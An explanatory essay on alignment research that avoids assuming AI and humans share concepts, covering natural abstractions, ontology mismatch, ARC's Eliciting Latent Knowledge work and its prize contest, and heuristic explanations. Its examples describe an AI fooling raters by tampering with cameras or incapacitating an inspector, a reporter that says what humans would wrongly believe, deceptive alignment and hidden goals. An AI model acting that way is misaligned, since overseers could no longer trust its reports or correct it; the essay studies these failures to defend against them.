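# Alignment approaches designed to work without assuming shared concepts

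## Shared concepts and what fails without them

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what the people who make and use them intend. Most plans for achieving it assume, usually without saying so, that a capable system will represent the world in concepts that humans share, or that at least translate into human ones without much loss. A mind or model's *ontology* is the set of basic concepts in which it represents the world. If a powerful system's ontology differed enough from ours, an instruction in plain English might have no exact counterpart inside the system, and a researcher who examined its internals might find nothing she could name.

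Several research programmes try to avoid assuming that people and AI systems share concepts. Some aim to train a model to report what it knows, whatever form the knowledge takes inside it. Others aim to explain or predict the behaviour of a neural network (the learned numerical weights that make up a modern AI model) with mathematics that no person needs to read, or to prove that a system meets a formal definition of safety. The value of these programmes depends on how badly the assumption could fail, which in turn depends on what it means for two minds to share a concept.

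### One gas, two descriptions

A litre of air can be described by the position and velocity of every molecule, which takes six numbers for each of some 10²² molecules, or by its temperature, volume and number of molecules. The temperature can be computed from the long list, using the average energy of the molecules' motion, but the list can't be recovered from the temperature. Yet the short description works just as well for nearly any purpose outside the container. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) explains why, using a box of perfectly elastic balls. Chaos amplifies the smallest uncertainty about where the balls are until only the quantities that stay constant remain predictable, namely the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. The ideal gas law uses just those variables.

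Now suppose that one mind thinks in molecules and another in temperatures. They share the concept of temperature, in the sense that matters here, if the state of the first mind fixes the value of the second mind's variable. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made this exact. They start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, namely that two models can agree on every testable prediction and have nothing in common inside. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things X₁ and X₂ (say, two well-separated chunks of the gas) but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*, Λ. Each agent's latent has to account for everything the two chunks have in common, so that anyone who knows it will find the chunks independent:

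P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

This condition is called mediation. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be, exactly when hers also meets a second condition, redundancy, which requires that her latent can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Temperature meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in either chunk, and beyond that reading the molecules of one chunk carry no information about those of the other.

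The proof starts with Bob's latent, which also mediates between the two chunks, so anything they share must pass through it. Alice can read the temperature off either chunk, so the chunks share it, and Bob's latent must contain it in some form. Redundancy is also necessary for Alice's guarantee. Bob is free to choose the complete microscopic state of either chunk as his latent, since each trivially mediates, so Alice's variable must be a function of each state on its own. The result also holds approximately. In a worked example with two batches of 1,000 coin flips, knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. The theorem then implies that someone who knows only the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

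It is unclear how reassuring this is, because Alice and Bob must already agree in their predictions and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Also, "is a function of" means only that the information is present, however hard it is to extract. A message encrypted with a public key completely determines its plain text, but someone without the private key can't feasibly recover it. Bob's mind could contain Alice's concept in a form that is just as hard to extract.

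### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's 2021 post set out the claim that would make most of this worry go away, and he divided it into three parts.

- *The world abstracts well.* For most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it. A gearbox designer needs the angle of each gear and can forget the atoms.
- *Many learners find the same abstractions.* A wide variety of minds and machine-learning systems end up with approximately the same summaries.
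- *These match human ones.* The summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

Some parts of the natural abstraction hypothesis could be true while others are false. The world might compress well in several incompatible ways, or artificial systems might agree with one another on concepts that people do not use. In the discussion under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader separated a "useful" version of the hypothesis, that good summaries exist, from a "unique" version, that there is only one good set of them and everybody arrives at it. Alignment becomes much easier only under the unique version, and the reader thought that rival schools within a single science are already evidence against it. Wentworth replied that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. People on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow, but nobody has a concept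 that is arbitrarily close to snow and yet different from it, which would explain how one person can learn a word from another after a few examples. He regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical question, and researchers still disagree about it.

### Grades of mismatch

*Ontology mismatch* occurs when a model's internal concepts do not line up with human ones. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered how a change of ontology affects an agent's goal. The agent has a utility function U, which assigns a number to each state of the world as described by its old ontology, O₀. When the agent adopts a better model of the world, O₁, its goal no longer has meaning because U takes states of O₀ as input. De Blanc proposed finding a map φ from O₁ to O₀ and using the composition U∘φ, which translates new states into the old ontology before evaluating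 them. His φ is a matrix that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old ones.

Alignment poses the same problem if O₀ stands for human concepts and O₁ for an AI system's. The mapping φ is easy to write down for the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees", even if the system represents the room as molecules, but nobody knows how to write it for "keep the people in the room well". The degree of mismatch depends on what is wrong with φ.

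**The concept is there but hard to find.** The model has a variable close to the human one, but it is unlabeled and hidden among many others. The translation is short, but we have to search for it. The reader who doubted uniqueness was hopeful about this case, and thought we could let the system learn a wide range of useful abstractions and then check which of them are ours.

**The translation is very long.** Wentworth (2024), in the discussion under his post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, illustrated this with an imaginary AI that models the whole world directly in quantum fields. The model contains simulated humans, and so in some sense human concepts, but the AI never reasons with those concepts. Anyone giving it an instruction would have to specify that instruction at the quantum level. Wentworth uses the example to show that a system could be highly capable, and could predict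 and deal with humans, without using a human ontology anywhere, though he does not expect anyone to build such a system. Length matters because training has to pick out the right translation very precisely from a great many similar ones that are slightly wrong.

**No faithful translation exists.** The 2024 post treats this as the extreme case of a long translation, one too long to fit inside the system at all. Translation can also be impossible because the system has discarded the information it would need. A mind that keeps only the temperature of a gas, for example, cannot recover the velocity of any particular molecule. One commenter objected that so complete a mismatch would weaken the AI too. A system that cannot grasp what we want could not read our physics books either, so it would have to redo science by slow experiment while humans still had time to unplug it. This seems a good reason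 to doubt that the extreme case will happen, but a weaker reason to reject it as a test of methods. The objection also doesn't apply to very long translations, where the system predicts us well without our concepts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a well-known pessimist about AI, thinks an AI is more likely to share some human concepts than others. Wentworth had guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, citing a 2022 list in which Yudkowsky called AI thought "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In a reply under Wentworth's 2024 post, Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because any good predictor could find electrons in the environment. He expects less agreement on concepts about actions and what one can do with things, and least on *reflective*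 concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them. He gives the example "easy to understand", because easiness is not in the environment and a system with nothing like effort may have no such category. He counts human values and corrigibility (an AI system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down) as heavily reflective.

I suspect most readers of that exchange would find this grade the most plausible, but it is awkward because the concepts that carry over are the ones alignment needs least. Commenters on the 2021 post had made similar points about humans. One wrote that "tree" depends mostly on trees, whereas "justice" depends in part on inherited social instincts with a long and accidental history. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep their course by tracking an imagined third island against the stars. Western anthropologists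 took the island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators struggled to see what a bird's-eye chart represented, even though these were people with the same kind of brain doing the same job.

One commenter replied to Yudkowsky that human behaviour, like human values, depends on human internals, so representing what people want may well be an efficient way for a system to predict their behaviour. The commenter added that this representation need not have anything to do with the system's own goals. It would still be there for researchers to find, which moves values up from "no translation" to "hard to find".

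### Which plans need a translation

Wentworth's 2024 post deliberately takes the extreme case to see which alignment plans would still work. It assumes that somebody will build superhuman agents that optimise for goals, and that nobody can translate human concepts into the agents' ontology faithfully and robustly. The first plan to fail is full value alignment, in which a system itself has human values. People value trees, cars and other people, so giving a system those values requires a translation φ for every object they mention.

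Even a system with no values beyond obedience needs the same human concepts to follow instructions as meant, because the instructions are made up of those concepts. If it cannot represent them, it will carry out some other order. Corrigibility needs the system to represent who its overseers are and what counts as resisting them. Wentworth allows one exception, which he describes as one of Yudkowsky's hopes, that corrigibility might be such a natural concept that it translates even into a very alien mind. Yudkowsky's remark that corrigibility is reflective makes this seem unlikely. Asking only that the system keep humans around does not help either. It would preserve whatever fits its own nearest concept to "human", and might replace us with something else that fits and takes fewer resources.

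Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, requires translating the model's terms into ours. Without such a translation, Wentworth expects researchers to find at best weak correlations that hold up poorly on new cases, even with better tools. He adds that a capable system would know that its goals and ours were bound to diverge and would have a reason to hide this.

The word "robustly" is important. A rough translation is harmless as long as nothing depends on it, but an agent that searches hard for the highest-scoring outcome will tend to find the places where the translation is wrong, because errors that raise an outcome's score make it look excellent.

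Another reader objected that a sufficiently clever system could work out what people would count as "the company" or as "accepting" a plan, and act on that. Wentworth replied that the goal itself, including "accepting", is still expressed in the system's own ontology. A further commenter argued that while a human overseer is in the room, the system only has to predict a physical person, which it can do in terms of quantum fields. But once it acts where nobody is watching, it has to answer "would a human accept this?" using whatever proxy for a person it happened to learn. The objector countered that someone could always be present, and that a system trained to predict human writing would get a lot of practice at reading opinions off its simulated humans. The exchange did not settle the disagreement, and an experiment could not easily settle it either, because the disputed behaviour occurs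 when the experimenter is away.

In his reply, Yudkowsky raised the separate concern that machine learning may be unable to point a system in any chosen direction, even where a short translation exists. He suspected that this was the source of more of the disagreement. Wentworth doubted that it was, because he has no faith in such training either. Solving the translation problem would therefore not by itself solve alignment.

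### Worst-case and average-case methods

One response is to study how real models think. A method developed this way is an *average-case* method, which its defenders judge by how well it works on typical models, meaning those people train or are likely to train. It may rely on humanlike concepts if those models turn out to use them. A *worst-case* method is meant to work however the trained model thinks, even if it thinks like the quantum-field AI.

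The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, is the main organization working on the worst-case approach. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Its *Eliciting latent knowledge* approaches this problem through a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy, the breaker tries to construct a case in which it works poorly, and the builder then has to change the strategy to handle that case. Researchers can reject a bad idea this way on paper in an afternoon, without needing a superhuman model. But because the breaker does not have to show that a case is likely, the game can also rule out strategies that would have worked on every model anyone ever builds.

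Two questions therefore apply to each of these programmes. The first is where human concepts come back in. Even if a method doesn't assume that the model thinks as we do, people still have to decide what counts as a good answer, a dangerous output or a safe outcome, and they decide in human terms. A programme can confine those terms to a few labelled examples or a formal definition, or it may only have moved the problem of translating between the model's concepts and ours to a place where it is harder to see.

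The second question is how much *tractability* the method gives up, meaning how much progress a given amount of research effort is likely to produce. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes ARC's plan as a backup in case more ordinary methods fail. The plan depends on two claims. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was in the first place, which he thinks is less likely than not.

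## Getting a model to report what it knows, in the worst case

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the worst-case problem in a report that ARC published in December 2021. They considered a model that predicts the future well, and whose predictions depend on facts that its users can't see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) means training such a model to report what it knows, rather than what a human would conclude from the visible evidence. The researchers did not solve the problem, but they proposed a series of training strategies and, for each one, described a situation in which it would fail.

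### The SmartVault

The running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a camera and a vast number of actuators. The owner can watch the room but doesn't know how to operate the actuators to stop a skilled burglar, so an AI system does it for her. The system's core is a *predictor*, a network that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video the second model rates highly.

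Some highly rated videos come from plans that fail to protect the diamond. The vault could swap the diamond for a fake, or let the burglar take it and feed the camera a false picture. The raters see only the video, so they rate these plans as highly as plans that work.

More cameras would help up to a point. But ARC warns that extra sensors may stop working against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and that it seems dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Even a person who inspects the vault and writes down what she finds is only another sensor, because a capable enough system could incapacitate her and write the note itself.

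But if the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after the burglar has stolen it, its computation must somehow represent the tampering. ARC wants to use this by adding a *reporter*, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering would have worked.

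### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can already answer. A weak AI operates the vault simply enough for human labellers to follow everything, and training rewards the reporter for matching their answers. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only clumsily. Developers hope the reporter will still answer truthfully when a much stronger system makes plans that no human can follow.

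To see whether it would, ARC imagines a simplified world in which the predictor and the human labellers both reason with a *Bayes net*, a diagram whose nodes are variables, such as the voltage on a wire or whether the diamond is in the room, and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Given some footage and actions, each side works out the probability of each possible value of its other nodes. The two nets have different nodes. The predictor's might have one for every point in space, recording what is there, while the labellers' has a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

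The *direct translator* is the reporter we want. It computes each of the human's nodes from the predictor's nodes. For the diamond, it searches the points in space until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the human's options covers that location. It does the same job as the map φ that De Blanc proposed for translating new states into an old ontology.

The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor. It feeds them into a copy of the human's Bayes net to work out what a person who watched that video would believe. It therefore gives the same answers as a human observer, including the mistaken ones.

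| What happens | What the video shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI, diamond stays | A diamond | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| Weak AI tampers clumsily, diamond goes | Obvious tampering | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Strong AI swaps in a perfect fake | A diamond | None in training | Gone | In the room |

The reporters disagree only in the last row, and the training data contain no cases like it because nobody could have labelled them reliably. Both reporters score the same on the training data, so the data don't determine which one training will produce. If the labellers make a mistake, the simulator scores better because it copies the mistake and the translator doesn't. ARC mostly sets labelling errors aside because it thinks that enough care could achieve very low error rates, perhaps one in a billion, and that any training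 method with a real bias toward the translator would still produce it despite a few errors.

### What counts as winning

In ARC's game between a builder and a breaker, the breaker tests the builder's training strategy by describing a case, including how the predictor reasons and how the humans answer questions. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder can then ask for more detail, show that the details contradict each other, or argue that training would find the good reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new case.

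A case can refute a strategy if it is consistent and physically possible. A predictor that does inference in a Bayes net meets both conditions, so a strategy that fails on such a predictor has failed. ARC accepts that real networks will be much messier. It argues that a messy predictor would probably do something like this inference some of the time, and that it would be strange if an honest reporter were possible in the messy case but not in the clean one.

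The breaker's counterexample must also meet three conditions. The model must understand the question, which it could show, for instance, by predicting how people would use the same words in almost any hypothetical case. Its answer must be plainly wrong about something concrete. And it must know that the answer is wrong, which is clearest when it correctly predicts the consequences of an event but denies that the event took place. Nobody has a formal definition of "know", so ARC leaves it to human judgement whether the model knows. ARC considers this tolerable because existing strategies fail in ways that nobody would dispute.

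ARC deliberately restricts the problem to plain questions and calls this version "narrow" ELK. If someone replaces your chair with an identical one, a reporter must not tell you that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. But if tiny machines in Bob's brain affected which random number he picked, "it was random" is an acceptable answer, because the person who asked had no better explanation in mind. If Bob says that Paris is the capital of France, and a machine in his hollowed-out memory supplied the answer, the reporter must not give the explanation people would expect, that he learned it and remembers it, because that would be false.

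A solution must also use only a little more computation than training the original, unaligned predictor, and the finished model has to run about as fast and predict about as well. Researchers call an aligned system's overhead relative to its unaligned competitor the *alignment tax*. ARC wants it small because, if systems that pursue incomprehensible plans turn out to be very effective, somebody will have a strong incentive to deploy them despite the risk. A safe system that needed ten times the computation would leave that incentive in place.

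### Better data

The human simulator does well because every label comes from a person who watched the video. A builder might therefore look for labels from someone who knows more. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then record what really happened. ARC imagines a camera with a hundred software flaws that a human could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. An observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer in training.

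The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, one who checks for all hundred flaws. The operator's trick uses only things humans understand, so good enough reasoning within the human's own Bayes net will uncover it. This reporter matches the direct translator's performance on all the training data. It fails later, when the vault's AI exploits something that isn't in the human net, such as an unknown effect in transistors that corrupts memory under conditions that look harmless.

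Perhaps, then, the humans should learn more. People extend their understanding of the world by reading, arguing and doing experiments, and AI assistants could speed this up. Proposals for training such assistants safely include debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, which breaks a hard task into pieces that a person can check. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that these proposals work. The operator could then use everything the assistants taught her to plan her tricks.

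However, the predictor acquired its knowledge by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights bit by bit to reduce its errors, rather than by doing science. There is no particular reason why the two processes should reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. ARC compares a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, with a model that can also explain why a given protein folds the way it does. The explaining model might well take much more computation to train. Since a solution can use only limited computation, the assistants may reach that limit before the humans have caught up with the predictor, and training can then produce a simulator of the best-informed human possible within the limit.

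If gradient descent is much better than humans at learning about the world, humans could use it to write their model. This technique, *imitative generalization*, searches over possible changes to the human's Bayes net and keeps the one that lets people, with AI help, make the best predictions. The human operates the vault and answers questions with the improved net, so she no longer lacks knowledge that gradient descent has found.

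But the search isn't guaranteed to find the improvement the builder was hoping for, one that teaches the human about transistors and leaves familiar objects alone. The best net might have no nodes for diamonds, robbers or rooms, and then the human could predict the video very well but couldn't label whether the diamond is in the room. It could also keep the old names while changing what the nodes stand for, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

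ARC does not think this is hopeless. Suppose that aliens gave us the code of the simulation we live in, along with the program that turns it into video. Working out the simulation's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the running code we might match its variables to everyday objects within a few years, and the right match might be obvious once we found it. ARC wanted a procedure that would recognise the right match in any model, but it didn't have one. It calls this problem *ontology identification*. In 2021 it could not say whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of what remained of the ELK problem, because a predictor might also contain a learning or planning process with its own knowledge to elicit.

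### A worked example of translation cost

If the data can't separate the two reporters, we might be able to separate them by how they compute their answers. Training can include a *regulariser*, which is a penalty on some property of the model other than its mistakes. Neither reporter makes mistakes on the training data, so training will favour the one with the smaller penalty. Two natural candidates are penalties on complexity, meaning how much information it takes to specify the reporter, and on computation time.

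Both seem to favour the direct translator, though less so if a larger predictor needs a longer translation. The simulator needs a complete model of how people think and has to run it to answer even one question, while the translator only has to know how each human concept appears in the predictor. An appendix to ARC's report uses Conway's Game of Life to show how the translation can get longer as the predictor grows. The game is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and that change according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and have learned that a few kinds of object move, flicker or decay in regular ways. Each kind of object is really a particular pattern of cells.

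In a version with invented numbers, there are five kinds of object, and writing down everything people believe about their behaviour takes 1,000 bits. The human simulator needs those 1,000 bits. The direct translator needs a picture of each object, and if each picture is a square n cells wide, with one bit per cell, the five pictures take 5n² bits. To check whether an object is in a certain place, the translator compares n² cells with its picture. The simulator's reasoning starts from the block counts, which the predictor has already computed, and takes 2,000 steps. When the objects get bigger, the blocks do too, so people still see about as many numbers as before.

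| Width of an object (cells) | Translator, bits | Simulator, bits | Translator, steps | Simulator, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

A penalty on complexity works when objects are 10 cells wide but selects the wrong reporter when they are 20 cells wide. A penalty on time works for larger objects but fails well before they reach 100 cells. In ARC's more careful version, the simulator's complexity and running time may also grow, but more slowly than the number of cells, so the penalties still eventually favor the simulator over the translator. Training a separate reporter for a single question would not help, because even one concept can need an arbitrarily long translation.

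The time penalty is more promising than it appears in the table. The predictor has already done the inference, and the translator can reuse the result, whereas the simulator must redo the inference from the video. Inference can be extremely hard, as it is for an encrypted message. If the training questions required enough hard inference from the simulator, the penalty would favour the translator however large the predictor became. The breaker answers that hard cases may not help, because both reporters could be equally unable to answer a question about an encrypted message. ARC considered this counterexample much weaker than those against the data strategies, and left open the possibility that a clever dataset would avoid it.

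### Three subtler penalties

The reporters also differ in when they can answer. The predictor computes what the burglar does before it computes the final footage. The translator can read the diamond's fate from an early part of the computation, but the simulator needs the finished video, since people may see a clue at the end. For instance, a thief might put up a fake screen that later rips. The builder could therefore penalise the reporter for all the computation needed to produce whatever it reads, as well as for its own, which would discourage dependence on late, "downstream" variables.

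This fails when the human's belief is settled before the facts are. ARC describes a burglar who first rigs the camera to show the diamond for ever, and who will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, nobody will see a theft, though it isn't yet certain that there will be one. A reporter under pressure to answer early can save time by stopping as soon as it establishes *either* that the diamond will be there *or* that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, training can produce a reporter that says the diamond is safe even if it will be stolen.

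The builder might instead use the fact that a translator is specific to one predictor. For example, a translator might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would be meaningless if somebody rearranged the nodes. The human simulator reads only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. The builder could therefore penalise a reporter according to how many different predictors it gives sensible answers with. This is principled because a translator that fits only one predictor contains a lot of information about that predictor, so describing the two together may take little more than describing the predictor alone.

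A simulator can evade the penalty by storing a description of the predictor it expects and giving nonsense answers to all others. It can recognize the expected predictor with one random spot check before each answer. This adds only the length of the stored description, which can be short even if the predictor is enormous. The Game of Life has three rules regardless of grid size, and a physical model of trillions of atoms might need only a few laws. The builder can object that a good predictor must also know what the world is likely to contain at the start, including people and their psychology, which can't be summed up briefly. ARC replied that both reporters fully describe how people answer questions, so both help equally with that part of the predictor and neither gains an advantage, but ARC did not consider the question completely settled.

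The last penalty compares answers across many different inputs. Suppose some plans include a feature X, such as repeatedly reading the same spot in a computer's memory, that looks innocent but helps corrupt the camera. When X is present, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence of the diamond a 1% chance, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. People notice X but don't see why it matters, so they would give each event a 1% chance.

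The human simulator has to combine the predictor's videos with the human's beliefs. Half of the videos show a safe diamond, and a person who sees one would find tampering and a successful defence equally good explanations, so the simulator gives each a probability of 25%. Unrelated events with those probabilities would occur together about 6% of the time, but the simulator almost never reports both, because either is enough to explain the video. The direct translator reports 49% and 1% and shows no such pattern. A penalty on strange correlations like this one would count against the simulator.

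The breaker responds with a simulator that has learned what the checks detect and adjusts its answers to pass them. The simulator needs to know where human beliefs go wrong, which seems to require running the predictor on many inputs. But a model of intermediate size could be enough. If the human's net has N nodes, a model with 2N nodes might reveal most of the relevant errors, and running it many times would take far less computation than translating a predictor with 10¹² × N nodes. ARC called the general argument very far from watertight, and thought that some consistency check might still make honesty the policy that requires the least computation.

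Several of these penalties handle the simplest human simulator, and each fails only when the breaker adds another feature to the case. This made ARC optimistic. It had at first thought that no training signal would select for the translator, but by the end its researchers were unsure whether there was a fundamental difficulty or just many technical ones. Pessimism is at least as natural a conclusion, since ARC never ran out of features to add.

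### The contest and the year that followed

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to propose strategies. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any strategy that handled every counterexample so far, and $50,000 for one that ARC had not considered and that seemed sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break. Entrants had to deal with nine features at once. The predictor could be arbitrarily large and also have a simpler description than the human's net, translation could be arbitrarily long, and simulating a human could be easy. Earlier proposals had also relied on extra sensors or experiments to expose tampering, or on hidden tampering resembling visible tampering. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* had taken up these two hopes separately, and the prize rules allowed for both to fail. No later action might reveal the tampering,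 and hidden tampering might not resemble the visible kind in any way a human could understand.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists 30 proposals from 25 people, with $70,000 going to eight of them. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, the whole contest drew 197 proposals, and ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The full prizes averaged about $7,800. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 25 forecasters had put the chance of someone winning it at 31% in *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022).

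ARC said that several entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it, but that most explored approaches it had already considered. It also said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The convergence could mean that there are few good ideas and people find them quickly, or that the entrants started from the same place because they had read the same report. We can't tell which from the contest. The contest was also partly a way to find staff, which *Consider trying the ELK contest* describes as its main purpose, so modest scientific results don't make it a failure.

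In the original 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would be well on the way either to solving the problem or to understanding what makes it so difficult. Christiano gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change the whole picture. ARC later changed its approach and described a different open problem as central to its work on ELK, that of formalising the presumption of independence. This presumption is the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. The new problem grew out of the idea that ARC was most excited about in the 2021 report and least able to make precise, which was to look at the reasons why a reporter's answers fit together.

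### Whether the counterexamples matter if they never occur

Many researchers would object that nobody has trained a predictor like the breaker's, and perhaps nobody ever will. Real networks might mostly use human concepts, and the simple strategy of training on easy questions might produce an honest reporter every time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes much of this. It told contest entrants that such situations "may or may not come up in practice", and its report called it plausible at first sight that the most natural way to answer questions is to translate what the predictor already represents. ARC also thought that a predictor which represents the world as atoms or strings, while people think in terms of solid objects, was a helpful picture but an unlikely outcome. It worried most about a messier mismatch, in which parts of a model's computation are not anything a human would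 recognise as an abstraction. Other researchers have since trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal state, to see how easily they can recover the truth from language models taught to answer falsely.

ARC's main reply is that a method relying on AI systems being unable to outsmart people may work well up to roughly human level and fail soon afterwards. It may be hard to study this failure or get clear warning of it until the danger is very close, and if progress is fast, there may be no time to develop another method. In the SmartVault example, the first plan that fools every observer looks to them like another success. Good results on today's models would therefore be weak evidence about the models that matter most.

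This is a strong argument for preparing for ontology mismatches before they appear, but a weaker one for insisting on handling every conceivable mismatch. A researcher could take the timing problem seriously and prepare for predictors whose translations are very long, without also requiring that the same predictor have a shorter description than a human's view of the world. ARC goes further mostly for methodological reasons. Simple extreme cases are easier to reason about than realistic messy ones, and the high standard greatly narrows the search for a solution if one exists, which Christiano rated at even odds.

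Discarded strategies can still be useful to someone who doubts that the extreme cases will arise. ARC said that if it had to make a powerful system safe at short notice, it would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that goes wrong is probably doing something like simulating a human, and a simulated human would not notice a well-hidden theft, so a report of tampering should be believed even when most of the reporters disagree. ARC thought it plausible that this would handle ontology mismatch in practice, but it was pessimistic about large models that run their own learning or planning processes.

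### Where human concepts come back in, and the price in tractability

ELK assumes that the things we talk about leave some trace in what the predictor computes, even if the predictor doesn't think as we do. The direct translator exists only if each node in the human's net is a function of the predictor's nodes. ARC admits in a footnote that it has no precise account of what these functions should do, or even of why we should expect them to exist. Its intuition is that both nets predict well because both correspond to the same reality, so one could translate from the predictor to reality and from reality to the human. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't limit how long such a function can be, and in the Game of Life example, length alone is enough to make training select the wrong reporter.

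Human concepts also enter through the questions, because people choose them, label the easy ones, and judge which answers are unambiguous. The narrow version of ELK limits the questions to things like diamonds, cameras and whether somebody is alive, which are close to the kind of concept that Yudkowsky thinks an alien mind might well share with us. It leaves human values to later human judgement. In ARC's rough plan for steering a powerful AI, a person uses ELK to look at the possible futures the AI is considering. She checks only ordinary things, such as whether she has eaten and is safe, and chooses which future version of herself she would trust to decide next. That version chooses another, and so on, until a much wiser delegate decides what the AI should do.

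This plan is weakest against manipulation too subtle for the questions to catch. In ARC's example, a person sees a skillfully chosen ten-second advertisement and five years later decides to devote her life to making paperclips. Nothing in between looks wrong, so narrow ELK flags nothing. ARC hopes to catch such cases by comparing her with the versions of herself who saw other advertisements, in futures that look equally good to her now. Nearly all of those versions think the paperclips are a bad idea. The comparison requires the AI to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, which ARC regards as a likely open problem even if ELK is solved. The AI never has to represent "manipulation" as a concept, but somebody still has to decide which futures to compare, and the unusual future is not always the corrupted one. ARC describes an atmosphere that slowly drives people mad. Ordinary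 air could be rare among the atmospheres the AI considers, and then the average verdict would come from people who had gone mad.

Testing a strategy on paper takes few resources, but the verdict is hard to revise. No experiment on an existing model can rescue a failed strategy, because the breaker's case doesn't have to resemble an existing model. The Alignment Research Center's contest set a lower bar than the game. A proposal could win a prize by forcing the breaker to find a new counterexample, without solving the problem in the worst case, so the 32 prizes don't show that anyone solved it.

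## Explanations that no human needs to understand

The strategies in ARC's 2021 report were all meant to turn a model's knowledge into answers that a person could read. In its later work, ARC looks for a mathematical explanation of why a network behaves as it does, written in a formal language for an algorithm to use, so no person needs to read it. ARC calls this a *heuristic explanation*, or heuristic argument. Like a proof, it supports a conclusion, but the conclusion is only a best guess, which a later argument can overturn.

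In the SmartVault, the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond. Normally, something in the predictor's computation explains this forecast. If the predictor also forecasts a picture of a diamond for a new plan, but the normal explanation doesn't account for it, an algorithm could flag the plan without anybody knowing which numbers stand for "diamond" or "camera". ARC hopes that explanations could also expose *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training because that serves some other goal, and would behave differently elsewhere. A full explanation of the good behaviour would have to include the hidden goal.

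### Between interpretability and proof

Interpretability researchers also analyze the internals of networks, and they usually want an explanation that a person can follow, such as "this neuron responds to curves". The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects to share some of their methods, but its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes two differences. ARC doesn't need people to understand its explanations, because it thinks we can't safely assume that the structures that matter for safety will make sense to us. It also wants to account for a network's entire performance, so it can't rely on convenient assumptions about how networks store their concepts.

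Formal proof would also remove the need for a human reader. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses an experiment by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who trained a small network on a simple algorithmic task and wrote several proofs, each giving a lower bound on its accuracy. One proof checks every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time. The shortest proves only that the network is at least 0% accurate. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave a higher lower bound for the same length.

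However, the guarantees got weaker as the proofs got shorter, and ARC doesn't believe that useful guarantees will ever be provable for large networks. A proof has to account for every way parts of the network might interfere with one another, even when the interference has nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Proving that something has no pattern is generally hard. For example, nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, or that a gas in a formal model spreads out across a room.

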